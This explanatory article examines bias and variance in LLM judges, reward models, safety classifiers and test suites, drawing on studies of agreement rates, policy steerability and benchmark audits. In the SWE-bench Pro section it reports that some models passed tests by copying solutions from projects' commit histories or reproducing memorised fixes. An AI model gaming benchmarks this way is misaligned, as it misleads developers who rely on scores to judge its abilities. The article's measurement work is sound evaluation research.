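# Bias and variance in automated evaluators and reward models

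## What automated evaluators do, and what bias and variance mean for them

An automated evaluator is a program that scores the output of an AI system, such as an answer to a medical question, a summary, a piece of code or a refusal. The score might be a number, a pass or a fail, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use these scores to compare models, to check whether a model behaves safely, and to train new models. An evaluator has a bias when its scores err in a consistent direction, and it has variance when its scores change even though nothing relevant has changed. The usual check on an evaluator is to count how often it agrees with people, but this does not separate bias from variance.

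People could do the grading themselves, but not at the volume developers now need. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Its benchmark had 80 two-turn questions and six models, which makes 2,400 possible comparisons between answers. It took 58 people to provide around 3,000 votes, barely more than one per comparison, and a new model would have meant collecting votes again. Programs have since taken over much of this work, often without supervision. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a survey of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a grader explicitly checked it against human judgement.

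### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, given written instructions to grade answers. In the single-score format, it receives a question and one answer and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the judge explains its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.

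Each format has drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and sixty make 1,770. Single scores avoid that growth, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise choice also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since a judge can prefer one of two proofs when both are wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading students' mathematics, uses single scores because a student needs a mark.

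A developer can add a rubric or a reference answer to either prompt. A rubric lists criteria and the points each one earns. For example, the judge in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) awards points on exam questions against defined criteria and levels. A reference answer gives the judge something to compare with. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had written in a separate call. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it graded wrongly, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

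A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, with no explanation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the typical construction as a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. Its training data consist of pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody supplies the numbers, so the training has to infer them from the choices. For that it needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

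P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fitting by maximum likelihood. For each pair, the current scores imply a probability for the person's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training. Intuitively, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the predicted win probabilities move until they match the win rates in the human data. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is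 about 1.1.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, whereas a 7 out of 10 from an LLM judge is at least intended to have one. A reward model's bias therefore shows up in which answers it ranks too high. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength and that human choices are noisy readings of it. One number per answer cannot represent the preferences of a population whose members value different things, or of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

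Safety classifiers have the narrower job of assigning a text a category or a probability that it is harmful. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on crowd workers' ratings and returns the probability that a text is toxic.

A test suite runs a program or compares an answer with a key, then returns pass or fail, using no learned judgement. HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, works this way, and so do multiple-choice exams. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), for example, graded its multiple-choice part by matching option letters. A deterministic test suite always returns the same verdict for the same output, but it can still be biased, because tests that are too narrow reject correct programs and tests with gaps accept broken ones.

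### What an agreement rate leaves out

Much of the case for LLM judges goes back to a 2023 result from Zheng and colleagues. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, choose between answers to the 80 questions of their benchmark, MT-Bench, and compared its choices with those of 58 human labellers, most of them graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped positions. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* still cites the headline figure of over 80% agreement.

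The agreement with humans found in 2023 has not carried over to newer models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The judges' median agreement with the users' votes was 0.22 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2023 figures convert to a κ of roughly 0.5 with ties and 0.7 without. The comparison is loose because Han and Kim dropped human ties but allowed the judges to return them.

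This need not mean that judges have got worse, because an agreement rate depends as much on the test material as on the judge. In the 2023 data, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models being compared widened. Those models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, and even a poor judge could tell those two apart. Systems at the top of a recent leaderboard are probably much closer in quality, so the verdict depends on taste. Han and Kim also stress that each of their comparisons has only one user's vote, and that user may have chosen oddly.

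Even on a fixed set of items, the agreement rate doesn't show in which direction the verdicts differ. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the rate as the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items, so every mismatch lowers it by the same amount.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the direction of a judge's mistakes matters. The study used GPT-4o to mark answers to questions about Korean fire-safety regulations as correct or incorrect, and then had two people mark answers from one model. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected, so it passed 62.1% of the answers while the humans passed 72.0%. Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, but the error in the pass rate depends on their difference. If the same 11.7%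 of mistakes had been split evenly, agreement would still have been 88.3%, but the judge's pass rate would have matched the humans'. Part of the judge's strictness came from the official answers, which were often short. GPT-4o treated them as complete and marked down more detailed answers.

Other judges err by approving too much. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and asked whether the model's reply acknowledged that information was missing. On 50 replies, GPT-5.5 as judge approved 17 that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected, and rejected one that that clinician had approved. Judges can also err in different directions on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of human-rights judgements, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged harmless text. For Fanar, the ratio was about fourteen to one in one set-up. ChatGPT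 erred mostly by flagging harmless text.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same thing in highly accurate judges. Their judges classified answers to hard exam questions with 96.5% accuracy on average, yet the share of errors that were false acceptances changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when they switched the model. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because they took an answer's correct label from the judges' own vote wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed. A mistake that nearly all the set-ups shared would therefore count as correct.

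Raw agreement can be especially misleading when failures are rare. Suppose 97 of 100 responses are faithful to a source and three are not. A judge that marks every response as faithful reaches 97% agreement but misses all three failures. Its Cohen's κ is zero, which is why it helps to report κ alongside the raw rate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports that two labels in its own validation had low κ despite high agreement because nearly all the data fell on one side.

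### The reference standard

A judge is strict or lenient relative to a reference standard, the judgement that counts as right for the purpose. This is usually the judgement of a defined panel of humans, and the panel must be defined because humans differ. In Afrasyab's study, the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the same 50 replies, while GPT-5.5 approved 84%. Its bias is therefore 32 or 14 percentage points, depending on which clinician sets the standard, and statistics cannot determine which clinician is right.

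A single human vote is an especially poor standard. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare research reports, with five experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The sample was small (ten pairs, with an interval of 54% to 80% around the judge's figure), but the pattern is plausible even if the judge is no wiser than the experts. When two experts disagree, either may hold an unusual opinion, and a judge that stays close to the consensus has fewer unusual opinions of its own. This may also explain the 85% and 81% in the MT-Bench study.

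### Bias, variance and two judges

An evaluator's bias is its average score minus the reference standard's score. Its variance is how much its scores spread when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed, the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge. Variance is calculated as the average squared difference between each score and the evaluator's own average.

The two combine into one measure of total error. Write each score's error as its distance from the evaluator's average plus that average's distance from the truth. Square the sum and take the mean over many calls. The cross term drops out, because distances from an average cancel, and what remains is:

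mean squared error = bias² + variance

Learning theory applies the same split to models retrained on fresh data. For an evaluator, four calls are enough to see it at work.

In an invented example, two judges each grade the same answer four times, and its true score is 6. Judge A gives 7, 8, 7 and 8. The average is 7.5, so the bias is 1.5. Each score is half a point from that average, so the variance is 0.25. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Judge B gives 3, 9, 4 and 8. Its average is 6, so its bias is zero, but its variance and mean squared error are both 6.5.

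For a single call, Judge A is plainly the better buy. But nobody has to stop at a single call. If the calls are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n and leaves the bias alone. Treating the four scores as typical of each judge, the expected squared error becomes:

| Calls averaged | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 0.65 |
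| 100 | 2.25 | 0.07 |

Judge B overtakes Judge A at three calls and keeps improving with more. Judge A's squared error never falls below 2.25, however many calls are used. This is awkward in practice because Judge A looks like the reliable one. Its scores barely vary, and only a comparison with the reference standard shows that they are off by 1.5 points.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a study of two such judges, both small, whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel. Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needed to reliably reproduce human preferences, using 23 pairs of systems where the human preference was clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, and on several of those pairs this was fewer than the number of human votes needed. With up to 100 verdicts per pair,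 Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the preference reliably on eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna failed on sixteen. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was on the wrong side of one half or too close to it. When it is on the wrong side, extra verdicts only make the wrong conclusion firmer.

How much a bias matters depends on what the scores are used to claim. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade how completely four models recalled facts. For every model, the judge's figures were 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the human ones, but the ranking was the same. A bias that all candidates share cancels in a comparison between them, but it still distorts a claim that a model passes 95% of safety tests.

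Averages over many items can also hide errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate the sentiment of sentences from 1 to 7 and compared LLM judges with VADER, an older program that uses a word list and fixed rules. VADER's average was off by 0.05 points and the LLM judges' by 0.07, but VADER made larger errors on individual sentences. Unlike Judge B, VADER has no variance across repeated calls, because its fixed rules give the same sentence the same score every time. It has a separate bias on each sentence, some upward and some downward, and these cancel in the average. Running VADER again would not reduce its error on any particular sentence.

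Whether an error counts as bias or variance can also depend on what the developer using the evaluator holds fixed. Afrasyab's four judges approved 86%, 78%, 67% and 64% of the same set of replies from GPT-5.5. If a developer always uses the first judge, the evaluations have that judge's bias. If the developer instead picks a judge at random, the differences between the four become variance. Averaging over judges reduces that variance but doesn't remove any bias that all four share.

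### Two error rates, and what happens when the outputs change

The mistakes in an evaluator's pass-or-fail verdicts can be described by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the evaluator marks positive, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it marks negative. If "positive" means a correct answer, the fire-safety judge of Chae and colleagues had a sensitivity of 85% (61.2 out of 72.0) and a specificity of 97% (27.1 out of 28.0).

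A judge's bias depends on the share of outputs that are correct, as well as on the two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. When half the outputs are correct, the judge rightly passes 45% of the total and wrongly passes another 15%, for a reported accuracy of 60%. When 90% are correct, the reported accuracy is 84%. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. Someone who knows both rates can reverse the calculation to correct the score, provided that the rates still hold for the outputs being judged.

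An evaluator's accuracy may change under distribution shift, a difference between the outputs people check it on and those they use it on. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models acting as pairwise judges averaged 89% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but 68% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences about safety. Some of the drop may come from noisier human labels in the safety set. Even so, a team that had checked its judge on RewardBench and then used it to grade safety would have expected about one wrong verdict in nine and got nearly one in three.

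## Evaluators that are too rigid or too flexible

An evaluator is too rigid if its verdict stays the same when it should change, and too flexible if its verdict changes for no good reason. For example, a software test that accepts only the original programmer's version of a fix is too rigid, and a judge that reverses its verdict because someone moved a clause in its instructions is too flexible. Learning theory has a standard account of why a trained model tends towards one fault or the other. It splits error into bias and variance, as before, but averages over repeated training runs instead of repeated calls.

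### Error over possible training sets

Suppose a developer trains a scorer on 50,000 answers that people have marked. A different 50,000 answers from the same source would have produced a slightly different scorer. Take one new answer and call its true quality t. A person who marks it gives y = t + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write f_D for the score from the model trained on dataset D, and f̄ for the average of that score over all the datasets the developer might have collected. Then:

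E[(y − f_D)²] = (f̄ − t)² + E[(f_D − f̄)²] + σ²

The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the label noise, which is the error that even a perfect scorer would show against a single human mark. The derivation is the same as for repeated calls, but with the noise added. The noise produces no cross terms because its average is zero for any dataset. The formula is exact for squared error, but it is only a guide for reward models because they train on comparisons with a logarithmic penalty.

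A simple scorer can illustrate both rigidity and flexibility. It finds the k training answers most similar to a new answer and averages their human marks. In this invented example, the marks have a noise variance of 1, the 1,000 training answers average 6 out of 10, and the new answer deserves a 9.

| Answers averaged (k) | Squared bias | Variance | Label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
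| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.001 | 1 | 10.00 |

With k = 1, the scorer copies the score one person happened to give the nearest answer. With k = 1,000, it gives every answer a 6. A developer would choose a k somewhere in between. For a long time, statisticians thought the same tradeoff applied to models in general, so that reducing bias would increase variance.

Large neural networks don't always follow the trade-off between bias and variance. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit even the noise in its labels, so according to the trade-off it should have very high variance. In practice, test error often falls again as the network grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data, a pattern called double descent, and bias and variance can fall together. The formula that splits error into bias and variance still holds, because it is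 an identity that applies to any model. The trade-off was observed in particular families of models, and it can fail in others.

An LLM judge has no setting like k, and the developer who uses it can't retrain it on fresh data to see how much its scores vary. The developer can still change a detail that should affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change, then do the same with a detail that shouldn't.

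### Tests that reject correct programs

Test suites involve no training, but they provide some of the simplest examples of rigidity. The SWE-bench benchmark asks models to repair real software, using resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the programmer who fixed each issue also submitted tests, which the benchmark reuses to grade the models. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, so they check whether a model's change breaks existing features.

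Tests written alongside a particular fix tend to depend on its details. For example, if the programmer added a function called parse_header, the tests may call it by that name. A model that sees only the issue and the original code may write an equivalent function with a different name, which the tests will reject. Such a test suite has low sensitivity, meaning that it rejects many correct solutions.

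OpenAI tried to remove these problems in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems from this set that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of those 138 still had flawed tests that reject working solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) breaks the figure down: 35.5% had tests that relied on function names the task description didn't give, and 18.8% had tests that checked for unrelated features from other code changes.

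The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed, where bad tests would be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have bad tests. Even if every other test were sound, a model that repaired every issue properly but couldn't guess the unstated details would score around 84%.

This bias affects some models more than others, so it can distort rankings as well as scores. OpenAI also found that frontier models could reproduce original fixes that had appeared in their training data. A model that reproduces the original fix also reproduces the programmer's function name, so the flawed tests favour it over a model that works the problem out.

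OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using a pipeline that flagged suspicious tasks from the models' attempts and failure records. It judged about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the full set, in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names of the original code. The two results are compatible because a broken task can still be solvable.

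Many of the broken tasks must have been possible to pass. If all of them, 30% of the public tasks, had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. To reach its score, the best model must have passed at least a third of them. Some of these passes may come from lucky readings of a vague description, and others may come from cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A rigid test suite can therefore fail an original solution that works and still pass a copied one.

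### Safety judges that keep to their own policy

A developer might hope to avoid rigidity in an LLM judge by writing instructions that specify exactly what should count. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether this works for safety. The 13 judges were ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models trained specifically for safety classification. The study mainly used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, plus 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024.

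Professional annotators had recorded which of five sensitive topics, if any, each prompt touched and whether its severity was high or low. Neutral information generally counted as low severity. Each prompt was then labelled "safe" or "unsafe" based on its topic and severity, according to a written policy. The researchers could therefore change the policy and work out the new correct labels without having the prompts annotated again.

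They defined two flip rates. Let J(x, s) be the judge's verdict on prompt x under policy s, c a note that explains an unfamiliar term in the prompt, and s′ a changed policy. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

context-sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[J(xᵢ + cᵢ, s) ≠ J(xᵢ, s)]

steerability = (1/N) Σ 1[J(xᵢ, s′) ≠ J(xᵢ, s)]

Each rate is the share of N verdicts that change. (Context-sensitivity is unrelated to sensitivity in the sense of true positives.) Neither rate shows whether the changes were improvements, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with the human labels.

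Notes on new terms raised the judges' F1 score on the English prompts by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the judge flags. The change ranged from a gain of 0.09 for the open model GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. When the researchers shuffled the notes so that each prompt came with an irrelevant one, performance barely changed, as it should with a good judge.

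On the multilingual prompts, the notes brought no consistent benefit, and the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts whatever the note contained. The judges may have been too rigid, or they may have been able to interpret the terms without the notes. The data favour the second explanation, at least in part. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rare words, and about 25% of the words in the English set were missing from a large sample of web text, compared with 3% in the multilingual set. But word frequency is an imperfect guide, because common words can acquire new meanings. One prompt used "learn Chinese", which had become an insult for athletes who might end up playing in China, and explaining this changed no judge's verdict.

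The judges did much worse when the policy itself changed. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so a question about where to find support for self-harm would count as a violation. On the multilingual prompts, the correct label changed for over 15% of items, but the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, so they missed at least two thirds of the changes they should have made. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

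When the researchers removed the original policy from the prompt, the judges' accuracy changed by no more than about two points. This suggests that their verdicts came mostly from training rather than from the written policy. Because the policy agreed with what the judges had learned in training, an ordinary check against human labels would not have revealed how little they used it.

Alloula and colleagues describe the judges as if they were updating a prior belief. Suppose training leaves a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a request for self-harm support is safe, and the text of a stricter policy counts as 20 to 1 evidence that it is unsafe. The combined odds are still about 5 to 1 in favour of safe. For a judge with even odds from training, the same text would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of unsafe.

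If this account is right, judges should be able to follow a policy unrelated to what they learned about safety. The researchers tested this with a policy that treated any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, and most judges scored above 95% on a set of sports and non-sports texts. In a harder test, they applied the same policy to the multilingual prompts, where the correct answer was always "safe", however offensive the prompt. Most judges also did well on this test, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% of the prompts wrong.

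The researchers also kept the two changed policies but asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe". Steerability more than doubled. The judges evidently could understand the policies, but the word "safe" seems to have made them apply the boundary they learned in training. However, the category prompt also listed, topic by topic, what belonged in each category, and this layout may have contributed to the improvement. Accuracy under the original policy was about the same in both formats, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the layout, because the judges hardly needed the text to apply the original policy.

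The extra flips weren't always correct. Under the first variant, the category format raised balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%, where 50% is chance. Under the stricter variant, it lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges graded a model's response along with the prompt. Accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons that Alloula and colleagues made under changed policies. The format is therefore worth trying, but developers would have to check it on their own task.

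Judges that were more steerable under one changed policy tended to be more steerable under the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with agreement with human labels, so a developer can't infer from a judge's accuracy whether it will follow a custom policy. Low steerability is sometimes desirable. A public chatbot's safety filter should resist text that redefines harmful content as harmless, and some developers may have trained their models to do so. But the same model is a poor choice for a newspaper that needs to permit accurate writing about violence.

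### Reward models that disagree after the same training

The formula for error over training sets describes reward models more directly, because developers do train them on human judgements. Variance over training sets can itself be split in two:

total variance = variance due to which data the developer collected + average variance due to chance in training on fixed data

Only the second part shows up when a developer trains several models on one dataset. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured something close to it by comparing ten reward models, all trained with the same settings on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The models scored answers from four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for each answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4.

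A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2. This is a large spread in the Bradley-Terry model, where an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. But a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so ten models could have scores that differ by constants and still predict the same preferences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, which cancels any constant, and found that it varied substantially too.

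This still doesn't show how often the models would rank different answers first, which a developer who uses the scores to rank answers needs to know. If one model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2 and another puts it ahead by 6, they agree on the ranking and differ only in confidence. The spread is useful as a measure of uncertainty.

The ten models were also not fully independent, because they shared every layer except the last. The researchers trained one complete reward model, froze everything except its final layer, and added nine more final layers beside the original. They then trained the ten final layers together for half a pass through the data. Only 20,480 of about two billion parameters could vary between the models. Ten separately trained networks could disagree more, because their internal representations would also differ.

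Longer training may have removed some of the measured disagreement. When everything but a final linear layer is frozen, the Bradley-Terry penalty is a convex function of the remaining weights, so different runs can't get stuck in separate local minima. Layers that start from different random weights move towards the same solution, and if they still disagree when training stops, part of the reason is that it stopped early. The experiment is good evidence that chance in training can affect a score, but its figures don't estimate how much a reward model would change with new data.

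### Judges that react to wording

A developer can easily rewrite the policy that an LLM judge applies. Two people writing down the same rules will produce different texts, and the judge's verdicts should not depend on which text it receives. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) sets out three principles for a judge that labels the actions of AI agents as safe or unsafe. The judge's verdicts should stay the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning, they should move in the right direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient, and any instability should be concentrated on ambiguous cases.

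The researchers took 500 records of agents' actions from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. A language model rewrote the safety policy in five ways. Three rewrites were meant to preserve its meaning. One changed the syntax, one swapped words such as "must not" for "is prohibited from", and one moved exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators compared the texts on six points, including scope, exceptions and risk tolerance, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. The other two rewrites deliberately changed one aspect of the policy, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid".

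Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, a judge can return different verdicts to identical prompts. Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times to measure this jitter, and subtracted it:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewriting − share that differ between identical reruns

Researchers tested four small, cheap models of the kind developers use for grading in bulk, and then the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

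| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips after equivalent rewriting | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The subtraction matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7–9% of its verdicts after some of the rewrites. That looks worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4-mini changed nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond its jitter, and changing the syntax flipped 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's, the largest single effect. In 153 cases, Gemini 3 Flash also answered a rewritten policy in a format that the researchers' software couldn't read. Counting each of these as a flip raises its excess from 7.6% to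 26.6%.

Subtracting the jitter rate probably overcorrects the results for the noisier judges. That rate measures how often single runs differ from each other, but the researchers used the majority of the three reruns as the original verdict, and a majority is steadier than a single run. If they compared the rewritten verdicts with that majority, the subtraction can be too large by as much as half the jitter rate. The real effect for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be about two percentage points, even though the reported figure is −0.8%.

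Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges can distinguish real policy changes from meaningless rewording much of the time, and don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both with "comparable strength". The lenient policy flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips across the five judges went from unsafe to safe. Equivalent rewriting added less than 8% for any judge when the three kinds are pooled. However, between 2.9% and 7.4% of items crossed the line between pass and fail after a rewrite, which is still a serious problem when a decision is close.

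The direction of the flips doesn't show whether there were too few or too many. ASSEBench allows a rough estimate of the right number, because the records in its safety subset have both a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differed on half the records in the researchers' sample from that subset. If the records in the strict-to-lenient test had the same mix, and the two policies matched the annotators' strict and lenient standards, about 50% of verdicts should have changed. Under those assumptions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed too few verdicts, and DeepSeek V3.2 changed too many.

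The third principle is harder to assess from the published figures. The study counts a flip as unreasonable if it occurs on an unambiguous record after an equivalent rewrite, and 18–43% of the flips met that definition. But half the sampled ASSEBench records were unambiguous and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 30% of flips would meet it if they occurred at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 31%, roughly what its jitter alone would produce. DeepSeek V3.2's 43% is more worrying, because more of its flips than chance would predict were in the category that should have had the fewest.

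This affects the study's summary measure, the Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54, which is rated "Fragile", compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini, and Sol's entire deduction comes from that 31%. The unambiguous records alone give better evidence. After subtracting jitter, the excess on those records was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, all statistically significant.

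A judge can also be consistently wrong. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge labelled the refusal unsafe under the original policy and in every rerun, but switched to safe when the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the front. They rightly count this switch as a measurement failure, even though the new verdict looks correct.

The results give little sign of a trade-off between the two faults, in which judges that respond more to a real change of policy are also more easily swayed by wording. Gemini 3 Flash was the most sensitive to wording, but it responded to the lenient policy less than three of the other four judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol responded strongly to the lenient policy and showed no measurable excess from rewording. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that a developer doesn't have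 to accept one fault to avoid the other.

How much a judge is too rigid or too flexible also varies from task to task. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a different base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the four small judges to the largest. There was also little overlap between the records on which any two judges flipped. A judge's result with one policy is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

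### Testing one evaluator for both faults

Each of these studies supplies part of a test that a developer could run before relying on a judge. The test should check both whether verdicts stay the same under rewording and whether they change when the policy changes, because either check alone can be misleading. A judge that ignores its policy and calls everything unsafe will pass any test of rewording. If a judge instead chooses between safe and unsafe at random, about half its verdicts will change when the policy does.

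1. Collect outputs of the kind the judge will grade, and have people label them under the policy in use and under a version with a deliberate change. Choose the outputs so that the correct label changes for about half of them.
2. Run the judge several times on identical prompts to measure its jitter.
3. Reword the policy in several ways, have people confirm that the meaning is the same, and count the flips. Subtract the jitter, comparing single runs with single runs. This gives the rate of false changes.
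4. Give the judge the changed policy. Among the outputs whose correct label changed, and which the judge had labelled correctly before, count the verdicts that stayed put. This gives the rate of missed changes.
5. Among the outputs whose correct label did not change, count the verdicts that moved anyway, and again subtract the jitter.

The number of outputs required depends on how small an effect matters. Weng and colleagues give a formula for the false changes. With a jitter rate of p and an excess flip rate of δ, an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the usual 5% significance level requires:

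n ≥ (1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √((p + δ)(1 − p − δ)))² / δ²

For a jitter rate of 5%, about 185 outputs are enough to detect an excess of 5 percentage points, and 477 are enough to detect an excess of 3.

Measuring how often an evaluator misses changes can require a larger sample, because only the outputs whose correct label changed provide any information. If 15% of the labels change, as in the multilingual test, 200 outputs yield 30 useful ones, and a measured miss rate of two thirds would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If half the labels change, 200 outputs yield 100 useful ones and the margin shrinks to about 9 points.

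If a judge misses many changes, the developer can repeat step 4 with neutral category names in place of "safe" and "unsafe". A large improvement would mean that the judge can apply the policy but was defaulting to its training. If there is no improvement, the developer may have to use a different judge. If the judge makes many false changes, the developer can average its verdicts over several equivalent wordings, since errors that depend on the choice of wording behave like variance. Weng and colleagues list this as an open question, and averaging won't correct errors that occur with every wording.

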